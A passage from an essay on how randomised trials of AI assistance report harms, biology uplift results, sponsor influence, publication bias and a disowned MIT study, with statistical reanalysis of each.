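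These results are good evidence that performance drops just after AI is removed, but weaker evidence about skill. Participants who have just lost an effortless source of answers, and who are paid the same either way, may not want to do fractions by hand. The team gave the control arm a sidebar with three worked solutions and then removed it, so that both arms saw the screen change, but losing those solutions is unlikely to be as frustrating as losing GPT-5.

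### A follow-up that found no loss

The Argentine business-email trial had a different result. Immediately after the task, participants had to explain the root cause of the business problem and answer recall questions without the assistant, with money at stake. Cruces and colleagues report that the AI arm did no worse than the control arm. Less-educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and more-educated ones had a small gain that wasn't significant. With about 500 less-educated people in the analysis, the interval for their gain should run from roughly zero to 0.35.

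This doesn't contradict the other trials, because the follow-up asked about the same case participants had just worked on. Someone whose assistant had identified the cause of the problem could pass by remembering it, whereas the students in Turkey and the adults doing fractions had to solve problems themselves. A new business case would have been a harder test of whether people had become worse at analysis. Cruces and colleagues treat the module as a check on their main result, not as a general test of skill formation.

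Payment may also explain part of the difference. It gave people in the Argentine follow-up a reason to try, whereas people doing the fractions had no such reason when the task got tedious. A trial could test this by paying a randomly chosen half of each arm for correct answers.

### What the timing can show

A test given right after people lose access to the AI measures what they learned, mixed with passing effects such as tiredness and annoyance. It can't show whether the gap lasts. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the impairment persists for hours or days, and their participants had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who use AI daily for years, who might adapt or get much worse.

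Checking too early can also miss a harm altogether. Junqueira and colleagues describe a reaction to the blood thinner heparin that appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. In one trial, investigators checked for it only in the first five days after surgery, so reviewers had to exclude that trial. Loss of skill through lack of practice may also appear late. A translator is unlikely to forget much grammar in an afternoon, so a test at the end of a one-day trial provides almost no evidence about that risk.

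A delayed test is a better measure of learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI, then tested them immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there after a week, so AI doesn't always harm learning.

Delaying the test has drawbacks, though. More people drop out, and participants go back to using whatever AI they like, which blurs the difference between the arms. If the control arm gets the tool when the trial ends, as often happens at companies, a test three months later compares longer use with shorter use instead of AI use with none. A team that can run two tests should give one at the end of the trial and another after a delay that suits the skill, before the control arm gets access. The two tests should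 use different problems of equal difficulty.

### Loneliness and dependence

Skill tests can't detect emotional harms. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI looked for these harms directly in 981 people. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Everyone answered standard questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

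The trial assessed harms systematically and named them as main outcomes, which is rare and useful. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this.

The most alarming result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. However, the time they spent was not randomised. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove every pre-existing difference between heavier and lighter users.

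Some of the randomised comparisons are harder to interpret because they adjust for daily use, which was itself affected by the version people were given. After this adjustment, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But the voices led people to talk for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text. The adjusted comparison therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users. An unadjusted comparison would show the whole effect of getting one version or another.

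The study first measured dependence and compulsive use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so it could not detect any rise during that week. Average scores were low, at 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for compulsive use on scales starting at 1, but a few people could still have had serious problems. A harms report would therefore also give the number of people in each group whose scores passed a limit set in advance.

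### Harm to people who never used the AI

A trial of teachers shows why it is worth checking for harms to people other than the users. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a chain of Turkish schools to get an AI tool for preparing lessons or to work as usual. Intrinsic motivation (interest in the subject for its own sake) was 0.11 standard deviations lower among students whose teachers had the tool, and these students also found their courses less enjoyable.

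If the team had measured only how quickly teachers prepared lessons, it could not have found the harm to students' motivation. According to FutureEd, the harm was greatest among students of teachers who were already weaker, and those students also scored lower on final exams. This subgroup claim needs an interaction test before anyone decides which teachers should have the tool. The average effect on motivation is small, but a tool that saves teachers time could affect every student they teach.

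### Why "no harms observed" says little

Suppose a trial has 150 people in the AI arm, and none of them reports distress. The true rate could still be well above zero. If AI distresses a share *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* people is affected is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

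Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If none of the 150 people in a trial reports distress, the 95% upper limit on the rate of distress is about 2%. If a company then gave the tool to 10,000 employees, it could distress as many as 200 of them, and that would still be consistent with the trial.

| People assessed in the AI arm, none harmed | 95% upper limit for the rate of harm |
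|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is the size of the AI arm in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The median size of an uplift study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 participants. If half of them were in the AI arm, a study of that size couldn't rule out a harm that affects one user in 20.

The rule also assumes that the team would have noticed every case. If its questionnaire detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*, or 4% for 150 people. If the team didn't ask about harms, it can't calculate a limit. Junqueira and colleagues write that poor monitoring "does not provide evidence that no harms occurred". They also advise authors not to call a treatment "safe", because readers may think this means the treatment has no harms.

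### What prominent AI trials say about harms

Even trials that set out to measure a harm can lack a proper harms statement. Liu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the tasks "posed no risk of harm to participants", although their main finding is that AI made people worse at solving problems and more likely to give up. They presumably meant that a few minutes on the tasks would do no lasting damage. That is very likely true, but the trial did not test participants later to check.

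The main text of Shen and Tamkin's paper has no harms statement beyond the results on learning. The team sent the study to 58 people and 53 completed it, but the text doesn't explain why the other five didn't finish or state which arm they were in, if they had been assigned to one. Cruces and colleagues name the two ethics committees that approved their trial, but approval shows only that reviewers found the risks acceptable beforehand, not what happened afterwards.

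Some well-known workplace experiments report an outcome that could reveal a harm. Noy and Zhang asked participants about their concern as well as their excitement about AI, and the GitHub Copilot experiments recorded how often code failed to compile. Each outcome covers one possible harm, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone looked for others.

The guidelines written for AI trials offer limited help with reporting harms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* mentions wellbeing as something a trial can measure but focuses on human performance. CONSORT is a better source for authors who want a harms checklist.

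### Is this excessive for a writing task?

Drug trials may use coding dictionaries for hundreds of symptoms and independent boards to review deaths. Requiring the same of a 20-minute writing experiment would be excessive. It would make small trials more expensive, and testing for a long list of possible harms would produce false alarms.

The objection is right about the machinery but doesn't justify silence. Junqueira and colleagues note that even minor harms can matter when a treatment is for healthy people, because they have less to gain. Most participants in AI trials are healthy people who would have managed without the tool. The effort should depend on how long people use the AI, how vulnerable they are and who else could get hurt. For a short writing task with 150 people in each arm, a paragraph would do:

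> We named one harm in advance, weaker writing without AI, so both arms ended with a ten-minute supervised task without AI. The AI arm scored 0.1 points lower out of 10 (95% interval from 0.5 lower to 0.3 higher). We also asked everyone whether the study had upset them or caused any difficulty. One of 147 people in the AI arm and none of 146 in the control arm said yes. Three people left the AI arm before this question, one because the tool made her anxious, and four left the control arm, all for lack of time. We did not look for effects after that day or on anyone outside the study.

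The extra work is one short task and one question. A term-long trial in a school should add a delayed test, and one that changes how teachers work should also measure the effects on their students. If participants spend weeks confiding in a chatbot, the team needs a questionnaire before the first conversation, a threshold for contacting a participant, and a rule for stopping the trial.

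## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous work

In most trials of AI assistance, the most serious mistake is to report a benefit that isn't real. When the task is dangerous, missing a real effect can be worse, because a developer may then release a model with too few safeguards. Two biology reports from 2026 seem to disagree about the size of the effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices without it. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate on biology questions.

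| Item | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before the start, with a fuller analysis plan before unblinding | None mentioned |
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, 47 with science backgrounds who could program |
| Assignment | Random, in one batch, by an independent statistician | Alternating tasks for the 10, random for the 47 |
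| Comparator | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet, with an instruction not to use AI |
| AI | Mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with two more added near the end | Models from the same three developers, with one more added halfway |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Outcome | Laboratory work | Written answers and code |
| Participant flow | Diagram; 76 and 77 people randomised, all in the main analysis | No diagram; some percentages don't fit the number of people |
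| Main result | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without |

Active Site's report is much easier to check. The statistician used a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can confirm that nobody redrew the assignments. Two coordinators collected the participants' samples and mixed those from both arms together before blinded staff assessed them. Four of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

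The team also disclosed that it had lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original after the trial ended, and that it had replaced the registered significance test with one better suited to small counts. It made both changes before it knew who was in which arm, which reduces the risk that it chose them to get a preferred result.

### What the laboratory result excludes

The primary outcome was success at all three tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Participants worked with harmless materials. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance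 of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points, and the trial is strong evidence against a gain that large. But the planned gain was also a 2.1-fold increase, and the trial doesn't exclude a relative increase of that size. Reporting only that "AI did not help" hides this difference between the two scales.

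The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, as the usual approximation for the standard error of its logarithm shows:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The 4 and the 5 are the numbers of successes in the AI and control arms, and they account for nearly all of the result. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by *e*^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, gives a range of 0.22 to 2.8, close to the published interval. Two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

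Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted higher success rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. The team calculates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

An outcome that more people reach gives more information. The team had registered an easier milestone for each task, and the AI arm was ahead on the milestones for three of the four main tasks, though none of these differences was significant. In an exploratory analysis, the team also split those tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people repeatedly. They suggest that AI helped novices get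 started and get further, which is a weaker claim than that it helped them finish.

### Cell culture and the estimate of 1.4

Cell culture was the only main task that many novices managed. In the full analysis, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI (68.8%) and 42 of 76 succeeded without it (55.3%; P = 0.059). In the per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions or completed every task early, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 succeeded without it (62.5%; P = 0.025).

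Active Site led with the full analysis, as planned, although the per-protocol figure of 0.025 would have made a more positive headline. The per-protocol analysis leaves out 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. Two of those excluded from each arm had succeeded, so uneven exclusions don't seem to have created the effect. But as in any per-protocol analysis, the people who remained may differ between the arms in ways that these counts don't show.

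Both P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests were one-sided, so they looked only for a benefit from AI. This is defensible in a safety trial, but the usual two-sided values would be about 0.1 and 0.05. The team also didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes; a Bonferroni correction would have set the threshold at 0.0125. However, the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), which also suggests a benefit. The paper concludes that AI "did improve" cell culture performance, but "probably improved" would be more accurate.

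The much-quoted estimate that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed comes from an analysis the team devised after seeing how few people had finished. The team fitted four statistical models to the results of all five tasks, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement task, and chose the model that best predicted data left out of the fitting. That model predicts that novices would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a "typical" task of this kind with AI. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

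Pooling the tasks makes sense when data are sparse, and all four models gave similar overall estimates. But pooling assumes that results on easy tasks are informative about hard ones. More than three-quarters of the control arm passed the pipetting exercise, so AI could have multiplied that success rate by at most about 1.3, whereas on the hardest tasks the rate could have increased tenfold. The 1.42 estimate is best treated as a guess for planning the next trial. For the three tasks in the primary outcome, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

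### How large is a 4.16-fold gain?

The 4.16 in the Scale AI and SecureBio study is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds of being right are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" in the paper. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level, still a very large effect. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as success becomes more common. On one set of questions about human pathogens, scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, which multiplied the score by four and the odds by six.

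It is less clear how far the result applies beyond the people in the study. According to the paper's table of tasks, the group of ten supplied nearly 400 answers, while the other 47 people typically did one coding task each. Answers from the same person are not independent. Zhang and colleagues explain how they allowed for this when analysing participants' notes, but for the accuracy figure they mention only "adjusting for variability". Most of the people who did the written tasks were also staff, and some participants had experience in testing language models, so these novices in biology were not necessarily novices in AI.

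The changes during the study probably matter less. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The team stopped one question set early because some participants had found the questions online. The people collecting the data had not seen any results, so good results are unlikely to have prompted the decision to stop.

The study also found that novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets where the two could be compared. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices had up to 90 minutes on most of these sets. Experts might also have done better with three times as long.

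The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. All the percentages in that part of the paper fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, and not all of them had AI. The 77 may be person-and-task combinations, and a flow diagram would have shown what was counted. The 89.6% also comes from what people happened to write in their notes, so it counts anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as not having had one.

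### Written answers and laboratory work

The conflict between the two studies comes more from their different outcome measures than from their models and comparators, which were similar. A participant can get full marks on a written question by copying a correct answer from an AI, but in a laboratory they still have to recognise the right equipment, handle living cells without contaminating them and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

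A large effect on a written test and a null result in the laboratory could both be correct. Suppose success requires both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, and only one novice in ten has that skill. If AI raises the share of novices with a correct plan from 30% to 60%, a written test would show a gain of 30 percentage points, but laboratory success would rise only from 3% to 6%. With 76 people in each arm, that is about two successes against five, a difference the trial would almost certainly miss.

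AI can also fail at the planning stage. In molecular cloning, participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the control arm, but the two arms asked for the *correct* materials at similar rates because the models often gave wrong answers. AI is less useful when people already have the information. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper, and the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group (58% versus 53%).

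A written test is a reasonable early warning, but a laboratory trial is better evidence of what a novice could do. Neither covers every part of a real attempt. Active Site's trial, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks.

Neither result should be applied to later models without new evidence. Active Site warns against using its result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the company's assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Those were capability assessments, not a trial like Active Site's, but they are a good reason not to cite the mid-2025 null result as reassurance about a 2026 model.

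### OpenAI's 2024 study and the correction that hid an effect

An earlier dispute shows how a null result can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a randomised study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, which were scored by graders who didn't know which participants had GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift".

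In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction for multiple tests. It had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the significance threshold for each at 0.001.

With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at 0.05 has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting the threshold to 0.001 reduces that chance to about 25%.

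Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, because the study had one obvious hypothesis, that AI makes people more accurate. He is right, and total accuracy would have been the natural primary outcome. But OpenAI's report doesn't mention registering a primary outcome, so the uncorrected result is only suggestive.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the AI arm happened to include better researchers, it would tend to lead on every one. He also highlights a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. A difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 17% of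 the time.

The least justified part of OpenAI's conclusion was "at most", because with groups this small, the true gain for experts could have been well above 0.88. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought the conclusion might overstate the results. He made the same criticism of a RAND study that tested only planning but drew a conclusion about the risk of an attack.

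The comparison between experts and students is also hard to interpret because experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while students used the standard version. Experts may have gained more because of their expertise or because they had a more useful model.

OpenAI acknowledged that missing a danger could be much worse than a false alarm and called for statistical methods that reflect this. In one such method, the team decides in advance on the smallest gain that would worry it, and treats the model as safe on this point only if the whole confidence interval is below that gain. If the worrying gain in Active Site's trial had been a doubling of success, the result would have failed this test because the interval's upper limit was 2.62, even though the ordinary test found no statistically significant effect. Small trials would lead to caution by default,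 and a developer who wanted a reassuring answer would have to run a large one.

### Uplift trials in system cards

Developers report many of their own uplift trials in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in novices' work on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, such as those with 8 to 10 participants. Even with ten people in each arm, a trial can reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation.

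Anthropic describes two uplift trials in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The biological trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The table compares what the card's overview and chemical results disclose about the chemical trial with what OpenAI disclosed in 2024. The right-hand column gives a judgement about whether publishing each item could help an attacker.

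| Item | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic's chemical trial, 2026 | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 50 experts, 50 students | Ten chemists with doctorates | Negligible |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Internet only | Negligible |
| Assignment | Random within each group | Not stated | Negligible |
| Time | Five-hour limit; median about three hours | Not stated | Negligible |
| Model | A named GPT-4 version, plus one without refusals for experts | An earlier version without safeguards | Negligible |
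| Overall scores | Average gain in each group | A verbal summary | Low |
| Level of concern | 8 out of 10, which OpenAI treated as provisional | A description without a number | Low |
| Where the AI helped most | Results for each stage | A list of strengths and weaknesses | Moderate |
| Tasks and marking scheme | Withheld, apart from one example | Withheld | High |

Paskov and colleagues attribute many such omissions to safety concerns. Those concerns justify withholding the last row and perhaps the one above it, but not how researchers assigned ten chemists or how long the chemists worked.

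The missing items affect how strong the evidence is. Anthropic reports that the model gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but doesn't say whether "significant" means statistically significant. If the three chemists who went without the model were chosen at random, there were 120 ways to choose them. Even if all seven people with the model had outscored all three without it, the one-sided P value could not have been below 1/120, or about 0.008. If Anthropic chose the three in some other way, the result could be due to differences between the people in the two groups rather than to the model.

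The participants also don't match Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Both trials relied on people with doctorates, so they don't directly measure how much the model helps novices. Anthropic assessed known biological weapons mainly with automated tests and expert reviewers. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it applied the corresponding protections anyway. That is reasonable when the evidence is weak and missing a danger would be worse than applying unneeded protections.

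Anthropic's strongest evidence on novel weapons came from an exercise with no control group. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI expert, spent 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from a plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Expert estimates like these can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's trial of software developers. Including a few pairs without AI would have given a much better idea of how much AI helped.

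A developer could publish a paragraph like this one, with invented figures, without naming a single task:

> We recruited 60 science graduates with no laboratory experience. After all had passed a background check, an outside contractor randomly assigned 30 to use the internet and our model with safeguards off (the AI arm) and 30 to use the internet alone (the control arm). Each had two days to write a plan, and 29 in the AI arm and 27 in the control arm finished. Two outside experts who did not know the assignments marked the plans out of 100. The AI arm averaged 46 points and the control arm 31, a difference of 15 (95% interval 5 to 25). We had decided beforehand to add protections unless the whole interval was below 10.

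### Screening and the risks of the trial itself

A trial of dangerous work can teach participants something dangerous. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and completed training on sensitive research. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took their phones and watched them. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so the answers together didn't form a plan for any one weapon.

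OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly because every new person who learns this material adds to the risk. Each new model may require another trial, which would expose more people. Limiting exposure conflicts with the need for larger samples. Developers could reduce the conflict by testing several models at once against a shared control arm. With 25 people in each arm, three separate trials would expose 150 people, while one trial with three AI arms and a shared control arm would expose 100 and estimate each model's effect with the same precision.

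Active Site made the work safer by using harmless materials and unconnected tasks, so even a participant who succeeded at every task would not have made anything dangerous. Its published entry criteria don't include a background check, which seems proportionate for skills that students learn in ordinary biology courses. An ethics board approved the trial, and advisers on biosecurity and national security authorised publication after considering the risks.

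Screening also limits who the results apply to. People who pass a background check and work for an hourly wage may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. They may also be more capable, since OpenAI's students were more educated and experienced than the company had expected. A report should therefore state the entry checks and how many people failed them.

A trial report should also state whether anything went wrong, such as an injury, a leak of the tasks or unauthorised use of a model without safeguards. Active Site states that its trial meets the CONSORT 2025 guidelines, which include reporting harms in each arm. The main text describes the safety training and precautions but doesn't give the number of accidents among the 153 beginners during eight weeks of laboratory work.

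## Sponsors, unpublished results and access to data

OpenAI and Anthropic ran uplift trials on their own models, so each company had a stake in the result. Readers need to know about such a stake, even though it doesn't make the findings wrong, and three items in CONSORT 2025 cover this. Authors name everyone who gave money or other support and describe the funders' role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. They disclose their own conflicts of interest, such as a job at the company whose product is being tested. They also explain where others can get the data and the analysis code.

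"Other support" is important in AI trials because a developer that provides no funding may still supply free accounts, a version of the model that nobody else can use, or the records of who used the model.

### Four decisions that a sponsor can influence

Suppose the company that makes the translation tool pays for the translators' trial. It could get a flattering result without falsifying anything.

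| Decision | How it could favour the tool | What authors should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use only the kinds of document that the tool handles well | Who chose the documents, and from what range |
| Comparator | Give the control arm a printed dictionary (a gain of 2 pages a day) instead of older software (0.3) | Who chose it, and what translators normally use |
| Outcome | Count pages and ignore clients' corrections | Who chose the main outcome, and when |
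| Publication | Release only the trials that find a gain | Whether the company could delay, edit or stop the report |

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 methodological studies in medicine, which found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). The measured effects differed less. On average, industry-funded trials exaggerated them by about 5%, which chance could explain. Trials with a high risk of influence by the funder exaggerated them by 12% (3% to 19%).

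A funder's role therefore seems to matter more than its name, but authors often report only the name. Of 200 medical trials published in 2015, 89% had a funding statement, but only half described what the funder did. These figures may not carry over to AI. Organisations with nothing to sell can also have a stake in the results. For example, one that warns about AI risk might prefer a trial that finds danger. Hopewell and colleagues note that researchers have studied this kind of influence much less.

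### Three experiments with company ties

Hopewell and colleagues quote a trial funded by the drug company Merck as an example of good disclosure. The trial report states that Merck had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing, and it lists what three Merck employees did.

The GitHub Copilot experiments had a similar overlap of roles. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied both the product and one of the three groups of developers. Cui and colleagues still reported the abandoned Accenture trial, which lowered their combined estimate. A sponsor that controlled the report might well have left it out. But Microsoft's usage records for that trial had gaps that nobody outside the company could fill.

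OpenAI had more control over its 2024 study of biological threats, since it chose the tasks, the statistical correction and the wording of the conclusion. "At most a mild uplift" is a convenient finding for a company that sells the model. However, OpenAI also published the footnote about the correction, which let Marcus challenge that conclusion.

The third case shows that a conflict of interest can be hard to interpret. Tamkin, who co-wrote the study in which an AI assistant harmed programmers' learning, works at Anthropic. The assistant ran on a model from OpenAI, a competitor. The result could hurt OpenAI, but it is also bad for Anthropic's own business, because Anthropic sells coding assistants too. Readers can weigh this only if they know who employs the author and who made the model.

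### Trials that never appear

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 discussed 16 studies. Nine were published, four were under review, and the practitioners didn't expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. These reasons don't show whether the three had unwelcome results. The share of unpublished studies across the field is probably higher than three in 16, because the team started its search from published work and only one interviewee came from an AI company.

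Outsiders know of those three studies only because someone asked. Since 2004, the leading medical journals have considered only trials registered before the first participant joined, so even a trial with unpublished results leaves a registry entry. The World Health Organization also asks for the main results to be made public within 12 months of a study's end. An AI developer whose study involves a hazardous task could follow both rules by registering a vague description of the task and later posting the sample size, the effect and its uncertainty interval.

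Selective publication can exaggerate a tool's benefit. Suppose the tool really adds 0.5 pages a day, and its maker pays for 20 trials with 50 translators in each arm. About five of the trials will show a statistically significant gain, with an average gain of about 1.0 pages a day. If the maker publishes only those five, the gain will look twice as large as it is. With 200 translators in each arm, about 14 of the 20 trials will show a significant gain, and their average gain will be 0.6 pages a day.

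### Tests for missing studies

Selective publication therefore tends to make small published trials show larger effects than big ones. One common test is to fit a straight line to the published effects against their standard errors. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates the effect in an infinitely large trial. A second version uses the square of the standard error. In the example above, the straight line gives about 0.2 pages and the squared version 0.46, so the straight line overcorrects badly.

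Coupé and Wu (2025) applied both tests in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies. Their preferred average is a productivity gain of 16.7%. The straight-line correction reduces it to 7.4%, while the squared correction leaves it at 16.7%. They conclude that there is little evidence of major publication bias.

That is a little too confident. Coupé and Wu choose between models using a standard score for how well each fits the data, and the straight-line correction scores better than the squared one or no correction. The link between larger effects and larger standard errors was also strong.

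But expressing gains as percentages can produce such a link even when no study is missing. Suppose the gain is one page, with a standard error of 0.4 pages. That is 10% with a standard error of 4 percentage points if the control arm averages 10 pages, and 50% with a standard error of 20 points if it averages 2. When Coupé and Wu repeated the analysis with correlations, which don't have this problem, the corrections hardly changed their best-fitting estimate. So 7.4% is probably too low, though the true average could still be somewhat below 17%.

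Twenty of the 45 studies give a percentage gain in the abstract, and these gains average about 33%, so readers who see only abstracts will get a higher figure. Neither test can show whether company funding makes a difference, and Coupé and Wu did not include funding among the characteristics they compared. The search for registered hypotheses showed that missing results are a problem in economics generally.

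### A paper that MIT disowned

Publication bias distorts the evidence from real trials, and one prominent trial may never have happened. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a randomised rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The tool proposed recipes for new materials. Scientists who had it supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The output of the top tenth reportedly rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little.

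Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two of its best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. A witness cited it in congressional testimony the month it appeared, according to Dugan and Lahart's November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* also lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among those that referred to it.

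In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. He thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company would keep such a success secret. MIT held a confidential review. That May it published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), in which it states that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asks for the paper's withdrawal.

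MIT has not published the details of its review. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the data-use agreement, after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M, which roughly fit the description of the company, told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

### Which reporting items would have helped

Under CONSORT, a trial report should state where the trial took place. If Toner-Rodgers had named the company, anyone could have asked it whether the trial was real. But companies often insist on anonymity, and one of the three firms in the Copilot experiments is also unnamed. An editor or supervisor can still check privately with someone at the company, using contact details found independently. Finding them independently matters here because Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain corningresearch.com,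 according to Dugan and Lahart, and could have used it to create convincing email addresses.

The item on funding and support would also have helped. Toner-Rodgers thanks two funders in the paper's opening footnote and mentions ethics approval for a survey of the scientists. A full statement would also have covered the company's role, including who at the company approved the release of four years of staff records and whether it could review the paper.

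A registration made before the rollout began in May 2022 would have fixed the number of teams, which was 421 in an April 2024 draft and 221 in a draft from that September. Registries date their entries, so nobody could have created a convincing registration two years later.

A flow diagram would also have had to show how many scientists were originally randomised. The three groups that got the tool in turn add up to 1,018, but that total leaves out people who left the company, joined late or changed teams.

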